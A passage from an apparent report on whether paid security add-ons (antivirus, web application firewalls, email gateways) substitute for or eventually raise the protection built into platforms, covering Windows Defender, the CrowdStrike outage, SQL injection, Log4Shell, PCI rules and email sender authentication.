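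eWeek's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security* read the deal as a surrender to Symantec. For a user who bought nothing, it changed very little, because PatchGuard stayed in place with no off switch. The vendors got supported interfaces, which was roughly what Symantec had said it wanted.

Security vendors had a greater effect on the baseline when Microsoft left PatchGuard, its protection against kernel patching, out of Vista's 32-bit edition. Seltzer attributes the omission basically to consideration for vendors such as McAfee, whose products already relied on kernel patching. By Microsoft's count in 2010, only about one Vista PC in nine ran the 64-bit edition. If Seltzer is right, add-on security products kept a finished protection away from most Vista users, including people who had never bought such a product. This is the strongest evidence for substitution in the history of antivirus. But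 other 32-bit programs also patched the kernel, so Microsoft might have left PatchGuard out even if every antivirus company had agreed to the change.

Vista did tighten other defaults in both editions. It disabled the built-in administrator account, according to Microsoft's *Windows Vista Security* (2006). Microsoft's *The Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 Developer Story* also lists User Account Control, which ran programs with ordinary rights and asked before granting more, and a Protected Mode that limited what a hijacked browser could alter. User Account Control addressed the old weakness of Windows NT, where most programs ran with an administrator's powers. The vendors did not object to these changes in their public campaign.

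### A free scanner, then a default one

OneCare cost about $50 a year and sold modestly. In September 2009 Microsoft replaced it with Security Essentials, a free scanner that anyone with a genuine copy of Windows could download. Microsoft said it wanted to reach people who would not or could not pay. Security Essentials did not change the baseline as defined so far, because users had to download it themselves and several outside companies already gave away scanners on the same terms. In 2010 Microsoft began offering it through its update service to computers without antivirus, and Trend Micro complained of unfair competition.

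In October 2012, Microsoft made antivirus a default part of Windows by building its scanner into Windows 8 under the name Windows Defender. An earlier program of that name, in Vista, dealt only with spyware. The new Defender ran from the first time a PC was turned on, unless the manufacturer or owner had installed another antivirus program. Windows 7 still came without a scanner, and for years it had far more users than Windows 8. Many of those users got Defender by upgrading to Windows 10, which Microsoft offered them for free from July 2015.

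| Date | Microsoft's change | Effect on a user who bought nothing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2002 | Memo putting security ahead of features | None at first |
| August 2004 | Firewall on in Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Protection from worms like Blaster, after a free update |
| November 2006 to January 2007 | Vista, with PatchGuard in 64-bit editions only | Fewer programs with full powers; kernel protection for a minority |
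| September 2009 | Security Essentials, free to download | None without a download |
| October 2012 | Defender on by default in Windows 8 | A working scanner from the first day |

Defender was not a very good scanner at first. In October 2016 AV-TEST (2016), a German laboratory, gave it 3 points out of 6 for protection, while Kaspersky, Norton and Trend Micro all got 6. But paid products did not always protect better. In SE Labs' *Home Anti-Malware Protection* (2016), Microsoft's Security Essentials, still available for Windows 7, scored 73% for protection, well below ESET's 100% but above the 62% of McAfee's paid suite.

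Tom's Guide's *Windows Defender (Finally) Earns Top Antivirus Marks* reports that Defender was one of the weakest products in AV-TEST's trials in 2015 but later matched or beat many paid competitors. Microsoft attributes the improvement to a complete redesign that moved away from an engine built on static signatures.

From 2009 on, the record fits the hypothesis that bolt-on products eventually raise the baseline. Outside companies had spent twenty years showing that scanners were useful and that people wanted them, and Microsoft copied the function, made it free and turned it on by default. Competition probably also helped Defender improve. Laboratories tested it because there were rival products to compare it with, and a public score of 3 out of 6 is embarrassing for a company of Microsoft's size. The process was slow. Seventeen years passed between the releases of Windows 95 and Windows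 8, and for the last three of them Microsoft had a free scanner that it didn't ship with Windows. Trend Micro's complaint and the 2006 dispute suggest one reason for its caution.

### Kaspersky's complaint

Once Defender was the default, the dispute shifted from kernel access to what happens when an outside product stops working. In 2016 Eugene Kaspersky, head of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, complained that upgrades to Windows 10 removed or disabled his software as incompatible and turned on Defender in its place. He said Microsoft gave vendors too little time to adapt to each new version, and he objected to limits on how a product could remind users that their subscription had expired. Russia's competition authority opened a case, and in June 2017 the company took its complaint to the European Commission and Germany's cartel office.

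Microsoft replied that about 95% of Windows 10 machines already had antivirus compatible with the latest upgrade. It confirmed that on the rest it temporarily disabled parts of the antivirus product, then prompted the user to install a new version. In August 2017 Microsoft agreed to give vendors more notice and to let them show their own renewal messages, and Kaspersky dropped the complaints.

Baseline protection depends on what happens when someone gets a trial of an outside product with a new PC and never pays for it. An expired scanner no longer gets updates for new malware, so the user is better off if Defender takes over quickly and without asking. But the vendor needs a chance to win the renewal. Microsoft's settlement put a notice on the screen until the user renewed or chose Defender or another product. This is a mild restriction on the built-in protection, and probably justified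 to keep competitors in business.

### The CrowdStrike outage and the way out of the kernel

Vendors kept their drivers in the kernel after 2006, and on July 19, 2024 one of those drivers crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike, which sells security software to large organisations, had sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. The rules expected 21 input values, but the driver's code supplied only 20, and when the driver tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have accessed. In an ordinary program, this error crashes only that program, but in the kernel it crashes the whole computer. Many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but administrators had to repair many computers by hand, airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals cancelled appointments.

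Microsoft estimated that the failure affected less than 1% of all Windows computers. The computers that failed all belonged to customers who had paid for extra protection, but the disruption also hurt outsiders, such as passengers who had never heard of CrowdStrike. An add-on security product can create a new risk while removing others, and that risk grows with the depth of the product's access.

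A Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company couldn't close off Windows as Apple had closed off its own system, because of a 2009 understanding with the European Commission. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and had never raised the security concern with the Commission. The text of the undertaking supports the Commission more than Microsoft. It required Microsoft to let outside security products use the same Windows interfaces as its own products, so Microsoft could have complied by moving both Defender and the outside products out of the kernel. Apple did something similar from 2019, when it gave security companies an interface outside the kernel and began to phase out their access to the kernel itself.

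So competition law has slowed built-in protection in Windows, but mainly by stopping Microsoft from reserving privileges for its own products. Microsoft could still tighten the system for everybody, including Defender, but it would have to rebuild Defender. In 2006, Pescatore complained about the same asymmetry, saying that only Microsoft could touch the kernel and so it wasn't "a level playing field".

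After the outage Microsoft chose to build such a route. It met the main security companies in September 2024, announced a Windows Resiliency Initiative that November, and in July 2025 began a private preview of a platform that lets antivirus run outside the kernel, like an ordinary program. Vendors can choose whether to leave the kernel, and some have reasons to stay. CrowdStrike told the US Congress in September 2024 that a kernel driver can monitor more of what happens on the machine and is harder for malware to switch off. Unless Microsoft matches those advantages in the new platform, products that leave the kernel will protect their buyers less well. If it does match them, all of Windows will have what vendors asked for in 2006, supported interfaces good enough to make kernel patching unnecessary.

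### What field studies can show

This history doesn't show how many infections antivirus prevents. Two field studies come closer to measuring that than laboratory tests, which leave out the user's behavior.

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues ran their study like a small clinical trial. Between November 2011 and February 2012, 50 people in Montreal used identical Windows 7 laptops that the researchers had sold them cheaply. All the laptops ran the same Trend Micro antivirus product. The participants brought them in every month, and the researchers searched them for anything the product had missed.

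The product blocked 95 distinct threats on 19 machines (38% of the machines) and missed 20 on 10 machines (20%), so it caught 83% of the 115 known threats. Twelve of the misses were unwanted programs such as browser toolbars. Excluding those, it caught 92%. Commercial laboratories had reported rates of 98% and 99% for the same period.

The researchers conclude that at least 38% of the users could have had an infection without antivirus. The trial can't establish this, because everyone in it had antivirus. Some of the blocked files might never have run, and people who knew they had no scanner might have been more careful. The sample was also small. The 38% comes from 19 of 50 machines, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to a half, and one user accounted for 28 of the 95 blocked threats. Trend Micro helped fund the trial, and accounts differ on which of its products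 was tested. The 2018 paper names OfficeScan, a business product, while *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) names Titanium Maximum Security, a home product. This discrepancy makes the comparison with laboratory scores less reliable than it looks.

In the trial, half of the participants whose antivirus missed a threat noticed nothing odd about their laptop. Users who called themselves technically skilled had about five times the odds of an attack. Overconfidence or heavier use could explain this. The trial had no group without antivirus, so it can't show whether having antivirus led people to take more risks.

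The 2018 paper also cites a comparison that includes unprotected machines. SurfRight, a company that offered a free online scan, examined the computers of 107,435 users over 55 days in 2009 and found infections on 32% of those with antivirus and 46% of those without. That reduction of about 30% is far below 83%, but the two figures measure different things. If a machine is exposed to five threats and its scanner has an 83% chance of stopping each one, at least one gets through 61% of the time. People also tend to run an extra scan when they suspect trouble, which would inflate both of SurfRight's rates.

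The second field study has the opposite strengths. *Are They Real?* (Batchelder, 2016) presents a comparison that Batchelder made with Lalonde Lévesque, Jose Fernandez and Glaucia Young. They used data from millions of computers in ordinary use, so chance had little effect on the results. Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free clean-up program that comes with Windows updates, identified the machines with malware that their antivirus had missed.

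But the comparison needed a measure of what happens to machines without antivirus, and few such machines were left after Microsoft made Defender the default. The researchers instead used the malware that Defender encountered. This measure is biased downward because it leaves out malware that Defender failed to recognise, which happened fairly often around 2016. It is also biased upward because some of the files that Defender caught would never have infected anything. In addition, people with Defender were mostly those who had installed nothing else, and they may have visited different sites and encountered different malware from people who chose a product.

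The study is therefore useful for comparing outside products with one another, but much less useful for judging whether they beat Defender or how much antivirus helps. Its main finding is that product rankings changed with users' age, gender and socio-economic status, so the best product for one group may not be the best for another. Young worked at Microsoft, Batchelder had until recently led its anti-malware work, and Microsoft supplied the data on its own competitors. Given Microsoft's involvement, a conclusion that Defender was superior would have needed more scrutiny than one about how the other products ranked.

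### Separating scanners from other changes to Windows

Windows users are safer from malware than they were in 2003, but not only because of antivirus scanners. Microsoft changed much else in the same years, and the shift in how infections happen suggests that those changes mattered. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues recalled in 2013 that worms in the early 2000s infected large parts of the internet within hours, through open network ports and with almost no help from users. Ten years later, most infections began when a user opened an attachment, visited a malicious site or installed something. The Windows firewall and faster patching had closed off the first route, which antivirus had failed to do even though it was on sale throughout the worm years.

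AutoRun gives a cleaner test. Worms spread through this Windows feature, which could start a program as soon as someone plugged in a USB stick. In February 2011 Microsoft sent an update to XP and Vista that disabled it for USB sticks. Microsoft reported that by May, infections with malware that abused AutoRun had fallen by roughly 60% on XP and about three quarters on Vista, compared with 2010. Scanners did not change comparably in those months. Other things may have contributed, but a large drop in one kind of malware, right after a change that affected only that kind, is good evidence that the new default caused most of the drop.

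Antivirus testers see the effect of patching in their own work. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2024* (2024) explains that it is very hard to find attacks in circulation that can exploit software flaws on a fully updated copy of Windows 10 with up-to-date programs. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), which used 200 live cases, again tells users they can "dramatically decrease" the risk from such attacks by keeping software up to date. Automatic updates reduce this risk even for people who have never thought about antivirus.

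Patching doesn't help when the user installs the malicious program, so scanners still matter. In the Montreal trial, users had unknowingly installed all 19 of the toolbars and adware programs that the product missed. After Defender missed a single file in one test and scored 98.9%, Microsoft said it would have scored 100% with either of two other Windows features enabled. One isolates the browser from the rest of the machine, and the other lets only approved programs run. Neither is on by default on an ordinary PC. Few owners would tolerate a computer that blocked most new software, so a scanner that lets nearly everything run and catches most malware suits them better.

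## Web application firewalls: filtering requests instead of fixing code

A company that buys a web application firewall often owns the code that the firewall protects, whereas an antivirus customer can't rewrite Windows. The company can therefore pay for a filter, fix the code, or do both. Most such code is also built on somebody else's platform, which includes a programming language, a framework (a ready-made structure for web applications) and an interface to a database. The site's owner can fix a flaw in one site, while the platform maker can prevent it in every site that developers later build on the platform.

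### How a visitor's data becomes a command

Suppose a shop's website lets customers check an order by typing its number into a form. The shop keeps its orders in a database that takes commands in the language SQL. The site's code builds each command by adding whatever the customer typed to the end of a fixed piece of text, `SELECT item FROM orders WHERE number = `. A customer who types `1042` sees order 1042, but one who types `1042 OR 1=1` sees every order in the shop, because the database now looks for orders where the number is 1042 or 1 equals 1, and the second condition is always true.

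This is SQL injection, in which a visitor supplies part of a command where the site expected data. With other input, an attacker may be able to copy or delete a table of passwords. Cross-site scripting exploits the same mistake in a web page. If a site displays a reader's comment without marking it as plain text, a script inside the comment runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page, and it can act through their accounts on that site.

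### From request to verdict

A web application firewall inspects each request to a site before the site receives it. It parses the request, which means splitting it into fields such as the address, the cookies and the contents of a form, and then compares the fields with a set of rules. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of a rule as a field, an operator, a value and an action. Its example blocks any request in which a certain field contains "DROP TABLE", the SQL command that deletes a table. A furniture shop that used this rule might block a customer who typed "drop table" into the search box to find a dining table.

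Many firewalls decide by adding up points, as antivirus heuristics do. *Rethinking Web Application Firewalls* (Brandner, 2026) describes them as scoring systems in which one rule can change the settings of another while the firewall runs. The best-known set of rules, the OWASP Core Rule Set, is free, and many commercial products build on it. By default, a match with one of its critical rules adds 5 points, lesser matches add fewer, and the firewall blocks any request that reaches 5. The order number with `OR 1=1` attached would match a critical rule. A request that scores below the threshold reaches the site unchanged.

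The operator can make the rules stricter by choosing a higher "paranoia level", but this causes more false alarms. In a November 2026 test, *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) ran the Core Rule Set at its lowest level in ModSecurity, a free firewall. An automated attack tool sent 901 SQL injection inputs to bWAPP, a practice website with deliberate flaws. The firewall caught 792 (87.9%) and missed 109. The paper proposes a rival detector, which caught 96.9%, so a weak result for ModSecurity helps its case. The test was also narrow, with one tool attacking one site, but it used the firewall's default settings.

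As with antivirus, a catch rate of 88% per attack overstates the protection, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a rule that stops one variant often stops its close relatives. An attempt that gets past the firewall also does no harm if the site has no flaw it can exploit. The calculation applies best to a patient attacker with a particular target, while the 88% is a better guide for criminals who send the same request to a million sites and move on.

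Another approach is to define what legitimate requests look like and block everything else. This stops attacks that no rule describes, but the firewall needs a detailed model of the site. *WAPP* (2026) tested rules that a program had learned from a site's traffic. One rule for usernames stopped all 13 real attacks in the test but also blocked 28 of 43 legitimate usernames. The rule had a high score for the evidence behind it, so an operator who trusted the score would have locked out those users.

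False alarms of this kind help explain why many owners set their firewalls to monitor traffic without blocking it. In WhiteHat Security's 2013 survey, 55% of organisations had a web application firewall, but only about a third of all organisations had one that actively blocked attacks, so roughly two in five of the firewalls blocked nothing. Brandner notes that a firewall can also slow a web server significantly.

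### When the firewall and the site read a request differently

Some attacks get through even though the firewall has a rule that should block them. The firewall and the site usually parse requests with different software, and the standards for web requests are long and contain many optional features. If the two programs identify different start or end points for a field, the firewall may check a harmless part of the request while the site acts on another part. Better rules don't help, because the firewall never applies them to the part containing the attack.

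Akhavani and colleagues searched for such disagreements automatically. They started with simple attacks that all five firewalls in the study blocked, then changed only the material around the attack text. They sent 373,670 requests and found 1,207 distinct ways past the firewalls, all at default settings. That total counts each combination of firewall and web framework separately, and the researchers group the methods into 24 classes, so there are far fewer underlying mistakes. The paper's abstract lists Amazon's firewall among those bypassed, but its table of results does not.

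The study also reports that more than 90% of websites accept form data in either of two formats, which would let an attacker pick the one the firewall handles worse. That figure comes from the password-reset pages of about 50 sites, so it is only rough.

All the affected suppliers acknowledged the findings. The researchers also built a program that sits in front of the firewall and corrects or rejects requests that break the standards. It stopped every bypass in the study. But legitimate software also sends requests that break the standards, so a site whose customers use an old app that does this would have to choose between serving those customers and using the stricter check.

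### Keeping data out of commands

The fix for SQL injection is to stop gluing the visitor's text to the command. In a parameterised query, the developer writes `SELECT item FROM orders WHERE number = ?` and hands the customer's text to the database separately. The question mark reserves a place for one value. Whatever the customer types, the database treats all of it as that value and none of it as part of the command. Nobody has to recognise an attack, so rephrasing the attack gains nothing. (Prompt injection has no equivalent so far, because a language model has no separate place for data.)

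Database interfaces have offered parameterised queries since the 1990s, about as long as people have written publicly about SQL injection. The protection was built in and free, but developers had to choose it every time, and unsafe queries were just as easy to write. In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) argues that the real cause of such flaws is an interface that accepts any text as a command, because every developer must then assemble the text safely, and in a large program somebody will eventually make a mistake. Kern gives the same explanation for cross-site scripting in an interview with OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation.

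Google, where Kern works, began changing its database interfaces in 2013. The new ones accept only a special type of command instead of ordinary text. A developer can build this command from text written in the program itself, but not from anything a visitor sends. Code that breaks the rule doesn't compile, so the mistake never reaches a live site. A developer who needs the old interface has to get approval from security experts. Kern says the hundreds of applications using the new interfaces have had no reported SQL injection flaw in more than a decade.

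Google dealt with cross-site scripting in a similar way. Its web frameworks escape output by default, converting characters such as "<" into codes that a browser displays as text instead of treating as HTML. Hundreds of applications built on these frameworks have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. According to Google's overview of its secure-by-design work, the company also added the protections to older applications, and such flaws in its core products fell by 90% over ten years.

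These figures come from Google and count only reported flaws, so they may miss some. But Google pays outsiders who find flaws in its products, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain a decade without a report of SQL injection. It is less clear whether other companies could get the same result. Google keeps most of its code in one place, where a small team can forbid thousands of developers from using the risky interface. The maker of a public framework can only change the default, which developers can override.

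Several web frameworks did start escaping output by default, including Django, a popular Python framework, from its first full release in 2008, and Ruby on Rails in 2010. Both are free, so developers got the protection without buying or changing anything. WhiteHat found SQL injection flaws in 11% of tested sites in 2011 and 7% in 2012, continuing a decline that began when it started reporting in 2006. It suggests that newer frameworks were one cause of a general fall in flaws, but warns that its customers may have moved to less thorough tests, which would produce the same trend. Cross-site scripting was more persistent and still affected 53% of sites in 2012.

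In 2023, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* described SQL injection as "far less-commonly seen". But a safe default in a new framework doesn't protect a site written in 2003, and WhiteHat estimated that the web had up to 20 years of vulnerable code to repair.

One result in the WhiteHat survey seems to contradict Google's experience. The 53% of organisations that said they had a central library or framework to enforce security had 64% more flaws than the others and fixed them 27% slower. WhiteHat didn't define what counted, so an organisation with a single shared login module could answer yes. Having a safe library is also different from making the unsafe alternative fail to compile. The survey suggests that having a library doesn't achieve much by itself.

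### The payment-card rule

In the 2000s, the major payment card companies gave website owners a strong reason to buy firewalls. Anyone who handles card data has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its Requirement 6.6 told firms to protect their web applications against known attacks in one of two ways. A firm could have all its custom code "reviewed for common vulnerabilities by an organization that specializes in application security", or comply by "installing an application layer firewall in front of web-facing applications" (quoted in Ristic, 2008, *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*). The requirement was a recommendation until June 30, 2008, and compulsory after that.

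A code review finds flaws so that somebody can fix them, while a firewall leaves them in the code. Ristic, who made a living from web application firewalls, expected most firms to choose the firewall as "the less ugly choice" and worried that some would install it and never use it. In InternetNews' *The Tangled Web of PCI Compliance*, a vice president of The Barrier Group, which sells firewalls, makes the financial case for them by offering a moderate-sized product for $7,500 and asking how many lines of code a firm could get reviewed for that price.

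The review option soon became easier. In April 2008, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Issues Information Supplements* divided it into four alternatives. By October, the council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) accepted a test of the running site, by hand or with a scanning tool. Qualified employees could do the test if they were separate from the team that wrote the application. A scan costs much less than having specialists read every line, so Ristic's February forecast may have overestimated the firewall's advantage.

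The Council also described using both measures as ideal, but accepted just one because of the cost. It said that a firewall "does not eliminate the need for a secure software development process", which another part of the standard already required. Merchants with a firewall were therefore still formally required to write safe code, but auditors could check this less easily than whether a firewall was installed.

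| Version of the rule | What satisfied it |
|---|---|
| Requirement 6.6, original wording | A specialist firm's review of all custom code, or a firewall |
| Requirement 6.6, as clarified during 2008 | A test for flaws, by hand or with a tool, or a firewall |
| Requirement 6.4.1 in version 4, until March 31, 2025 | A test for flaws, or automated protection against attacks |
| Requirement 6.4.2 in version 4, since then | Automated protection against attacks |

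Version 4 of the standard removed the choice. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, Requirement 6.4.2 was a recommendation until March 31, 2025, and is now compulsory. The protection must be running and up to date, and it must either "block web-based attacks or generate an alert that is immediately investigated". This addresses Ristic's worry about firewalls that nobody uses, but it still allows a firewall that never blocks anything. A free product can satisfy the rule.

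Version 4 also still requires firms to review custom code and to prevent injection flaws while writing it, so a firewall no longer counts as an alternative to any other measure. But a merchant whose code uses parameterised queries throughout now needs a filter as well.

No survey seems to have recorded which option firms chose under the old rule, or whether those that chose the firewall later repaired their code. WhiteHat's survey comes closest. It found firewalls in most industries, but WhiteHat could not tell from the data whether the card rule had increased their use among retailers. Organisations ranked compliance first among their reasons for fixing flaws, by a very slim margin, and also first among their reasons for leaving known flaws open. WhiteHat explained that security teams "will do what is required and no more".

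That explanation is plausible and fits the fear that the rule encouraged firms to leave flaws in place. But the organisations that fixed flaws mainly for compliance fixed them fastest. Retailers, the group most affected by the card rule, most often left flaws open because they lacked the budget to fix them. A rule that accepts a firewall may still discourage fixes, but these answers can't show how often.

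### A patch within hours

The best argument for a web application firewall is the time it takes to change code. WhiteHat's customers took an average of 193 days to close a serious flaw after learning of it, and they closed only 61% of such flaws. Some flaws stayed open because the people who wrote the code had left, because an outside supplier owned it and didn't answer, or because the company planned to replace the site soon. WhiteHat knew of sites still in use more than two years after their owners had planned to retire them.

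An operator can cover such a flaw within a day by writing a firewall rule for that one weakness and leaving the code unchanged, which is called virtual patching. The rule can be much more precise than a general defence against SQL injection. If the flaw is in the shop's order form, the rule can require the affected field to contain only digits, and hardly any legitimate customer will notice. If a site needs 193 days to fix its code, but after one day has a rule that stops 88% of attacks, it faces about as many successful attacks as it would in 24 unprotected days. A rule as narrow as the digits-only one should stop more than 88%.

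The most famous test of virtual patching came in December 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described the flaw as potentially the most severe in years, Verdict reported. Log4j searched the text it was logging for special expressions, and one kind made it fetch an object from another computer. Because programs often log text that strangers supply, such as a mistyped username, an attacker could submit the right expression and make the server fetch and run the attacker's code. As with SQL injection, the software treated data as a command. The feature was on by default, so it endangered even companies that didn't know it existed.

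The flaw became public on December 9. Within about a day, the volunteers who maintain Log4j released a version with the feature turned off, but the fix was incomplete and more followed over the next weeks. Installing the new version took much longer than writing it, because Log4j was built into thousands of other products. A US government review board, quoted in Vumetric's *How to address the ongoing risk of Log4j exploitation* (2022), found that the library had no "customer list" and that companies scrambled to find where they used it.

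Firewalls were valuable in this situation because a rule at the edge of a network covers every web application behind it, including those whose owners don't know they contain Log4j, whereas someone has to find a program before they can patch it. Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of millions of websites, had rules against the attack running on December 10, and other large suppliers did much the same.

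The rules stopped the plain form of the attack, which automated scanners were sending across the internet, but they were less reliable against disguised versions. Log4j allowed one expression inside another, so attackers could break up the trigger in many different ways. The firewall and Log4j again interpreted the same request differently, because the firewall checked the fragments while Log4j reassembled them into a command. Suppliers revised their rules repeatedly in the first days.

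Web application firewalls could not stop two other groups of attacks. Cloudflare later found attempts from as early as December 1, before anyone had a rule to block them. Other attacks did not arrive as web requests, the only traffic these firewalls inspect. The expression could be in any text that a server logged, so players of the game Minecraft could attack a server by typing a message into its chat.

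Nobody appears to have measured what share of the attacks firewalls stopped. The review board found that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts predicted. Firewalls may have helped, but so may the rush to install patches, and some systems that contained the flaw were hard to attack in practice. The outcome therefore doesn't show how well virtual patching worked.

Log4Shell also led Cloudflare to extend some of its December rules to customers on its free plan, who until then had no web application firewall. In March 2022 it gave all of them a permanent basic set of rules against the most serious flaws, switched on by default. The free version presumably works as advertising for the fuller firewall Cloudflare sells, but it made a very large number of small websites safer.

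### When the rule outlives the emergency

A virtual patch meant as a stopgap can end up replacing the software update without anyone deciding that it should. In December 2021, a rule against Log4Shell gave a company time to find and update its software. If a server still runs the old version today, that rule is its only protection. The review board expected this to be common, calling Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in systems for many years, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Report of its Review into Log4j Vulnerabilities and Response* (2022).

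Companies have an incentive to leave flaws unfixed. WhiteHat describes a manager who can assign a developer either to a new feature, which will certainly cost the company money if it is late, or to a flaw that an attacker may never find. A firewall makes an attack even less likely, so the manager chooses the feature more often. This is the substitution hypothesis at the scale of one company, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

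In WhiteHat's comparison, organisations with a firewall had slightly worse records than those without one, although the method of counting should have given them better records even if they never repaired any code. WhiteHat counted a flaw as resolved if the owner changed the code or if a firewall rule blocked the attack, so firewall owners had an extra and much faster way to close a flaw.

The most likely reason is that many of them hardly used the firewall for virtual patching, which is consistent with the number that weren't blocking anything. If so, these firewalls didn't protect anyone, either until the code was fixed or in place of a fix. They may still have satisfied an auditor, since the Council's 2008 guidance allowed a firewall to respond to an attack with an alert. Firewall owners also reported breaches about as often as everyone else.

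When nobody can change the code, a firewall doesn't take the place of a possible fix. A hospital that depends on a program from a bankrupt supplier loses nothing by filtering its traffic, except perhaps some urgency about moving to another program. Firewalls do harm when a site's owner could have switched to parameterised queries in a week but bought a firewall instead because the rules allowed it, as Requirement 6.6 did for almost 17 years.

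There is much less evidence that firewalls delayed fixes by the platform makers. Firewall companies were already selling their products when Django and Rails began to escape output by default and when Google stopped its database interfaces from accepting ordinary text. The volunteers behind Log4j turned off the dangerous feature at once, although every major firewall supplier was offering a rule against it. People who maintain free frameworks have no sales to protect, and a design flaw embarrasses them in front of other developers even if users have firewalls. They also already had a remedy in parameterised queries, which did not come from the firewall industry. In antivirus, by contrast, Microsoft eventually copied the product that outside companies had been selling.

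## Email security: gateways, sender rules and changed defaults

No single company makes email, which runs on shared rules that let any mail server send to any other, so no company can fix a weakness in those rules by itself. In practice, most people depend on whoever runs their mailbox. *Unfiltered* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google or Microsoft handles the mail for roughly 40–45% of popular .com domains. For people with mailboxes at those domains, Google or Microsoft is the platform maker.

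The rules for passing messages between servers, known as SMTP, date from 1982, when the network linked a few hundred computers whose operators largely trusted one another. The sending server gives one sender address in a command called `MAIL FROM`, which tells the receiver where to return undeliverable mail. It gives another in the "From" line inside the message, which the reader sees. SMTP doesn't require the two to match or either to be true. Some mismatches are legitimate, such as when a mailing company sends a shop's newsletter, so a receiver can't simply refuse them all.

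### A forged invoice at the gateway

Suppose a hotel buys its sheets from a supplier whose email addresses end in `linen.example`. A criminal sends the hotel's accounts department an invoice that appears to come from `billing@linen.example` and gives new bank details.

The hotel has bought a secure email gateway, an outside company's filter that receives the hotel's mail before its mail service does. To install it, the hotel changed its MX record, an entry in the internet's public directory (DNS) that other servers use to find where to deliver mail. The criminal's server looks up the record, connects to the gateway and sends the message. The gateway checks the sending computer's reputation, compares the text and links with known attacks, and opens attachments in an isolated machine to see what they do. It may also rewrite links so that it can check them again when somebody clicks. It then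 forwards whatever passes to the hotel's mail service.

This invoice is hard to catch because the attachment is an ordinary PDF with an account number in it, and there is no link. The gateway may detect that the supplier has never sent mail from this server before, or that the invoice lists a new account for payment. But suppliers change banks and mail systems, so a gateway strict enough to stop every such message would also hold up real invoices.

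### The same invoice and three checks on the sender

The receiver can instead check whether the message really came from the supplier, using three standards that work together.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the supplier publishes a list of the computers that may send its mail. The receiver looks up the list for the domain in `MAIL FROM` and checks whether the connecting computer is on it. The criminal's computer isn't on the supplier's list, but the criminal can put their own domain in `MAIL FROM`, pass the check for that domain, and leave `linen.example` in the line the hotel's staff see.

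With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a signature computed from the message with a secret key. The receiver verifies the signature with a public key in the signer's DNS records. The criminal doesn't have the supplier's key but can sign with their own.

DMARC closes this gap by requiring at least one of the two checks to pass for the domain in the visible "From" line. The domain's owner publishes a policy for mail that fails: "none" (treat it as usual), "quarantine" (send it to the spam folder) or "reject". Receivers send reports that help the owner find its own forgotten mail systems, such as one for newsletters, before it chooses a strict policy.

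| What the criminal sends | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | Outcome if the supplier's policy is "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `linen.example` in both places | Fails | No valid signature | Fails | Refused |
| Own domain in `MAIL FROM`, `linen.example` visible | Passes for the criminal's domain | Passes for the criminal's domain | Fails | Refused |
| `linen-billing.example` in both places | Passes | Passes | Passes | Goes on to the spam filter |

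If the supplier's policy is "none", the first two messages also go on to the spam filter. The third passes the checks whatever the supplier does, because the criminal owns the look-alike domain. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a real campaign of this kind. On June 1, 2026, one attacker wrote to more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours, posing as executives to ask for lists of unpaid invoices or to redirect salary payments. The messages passed SPF and DKIM because they came from a correctly configured Slovak domain, and DMARC doesn't check the executive's name shown beside the address. They contained no malicious link or attachment.

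Forwarding also complicates sender checks, because a server that forwards a message usually isn't on the original sender's SPF list. Genuine mail can therefore fail the check, and the allowances that mail services make for forwarding can let in forgeries. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) examines these cases. *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) traces forgeries more generally to inconsistencies among the many protocols and services that each verify part of a message. Similar inconsistencies let attackers past web application firewalls.

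### Filters in every mailbox, and rules for bulk senders

Around 2000, an organisation that wanted less spam bought a filter or ran a free one. Gmail included a filter from its launch in 2004, and the big mail providers then bought some of the companies that sold filters. Microsoft acquired FrontBridge in 2005 and developed its service into the filter that now comes with every Exchange Online mailbox. Google bought Postini in 2007 for $625 million. This kind of absorption raises the baseline of protection, because people who had never heard of either company got a spam filter without having to buy it or switch it on.

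Sender checks spread more slowly. SPF and DKIM were both in use by 2007, and a group that included PayPal, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo published DMARC in 2012. But a mail service that refused unauthenticated messages would have lost much genuine mail, and senders gained little from authenticating as long as no service required it. Mail services and senders could therefore get stuck at the worse of two stable outcomes, like the interdependent firms that Kunreuther and Heal studied. A service as large as Gmail could change this by refusing unauthenticated mail, because few companies can do without reaching its users.

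In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, from October 2023, reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. It also announced stricter rules from February 2024 for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, and Yahoo introduced similar rules. These bulk senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and their marketing mail must offer one-click unsubscribing. The weakest DMARC policy, "none", is enough, according to Suped's *What are the recent changes to Google's bulk sender guidelines*.

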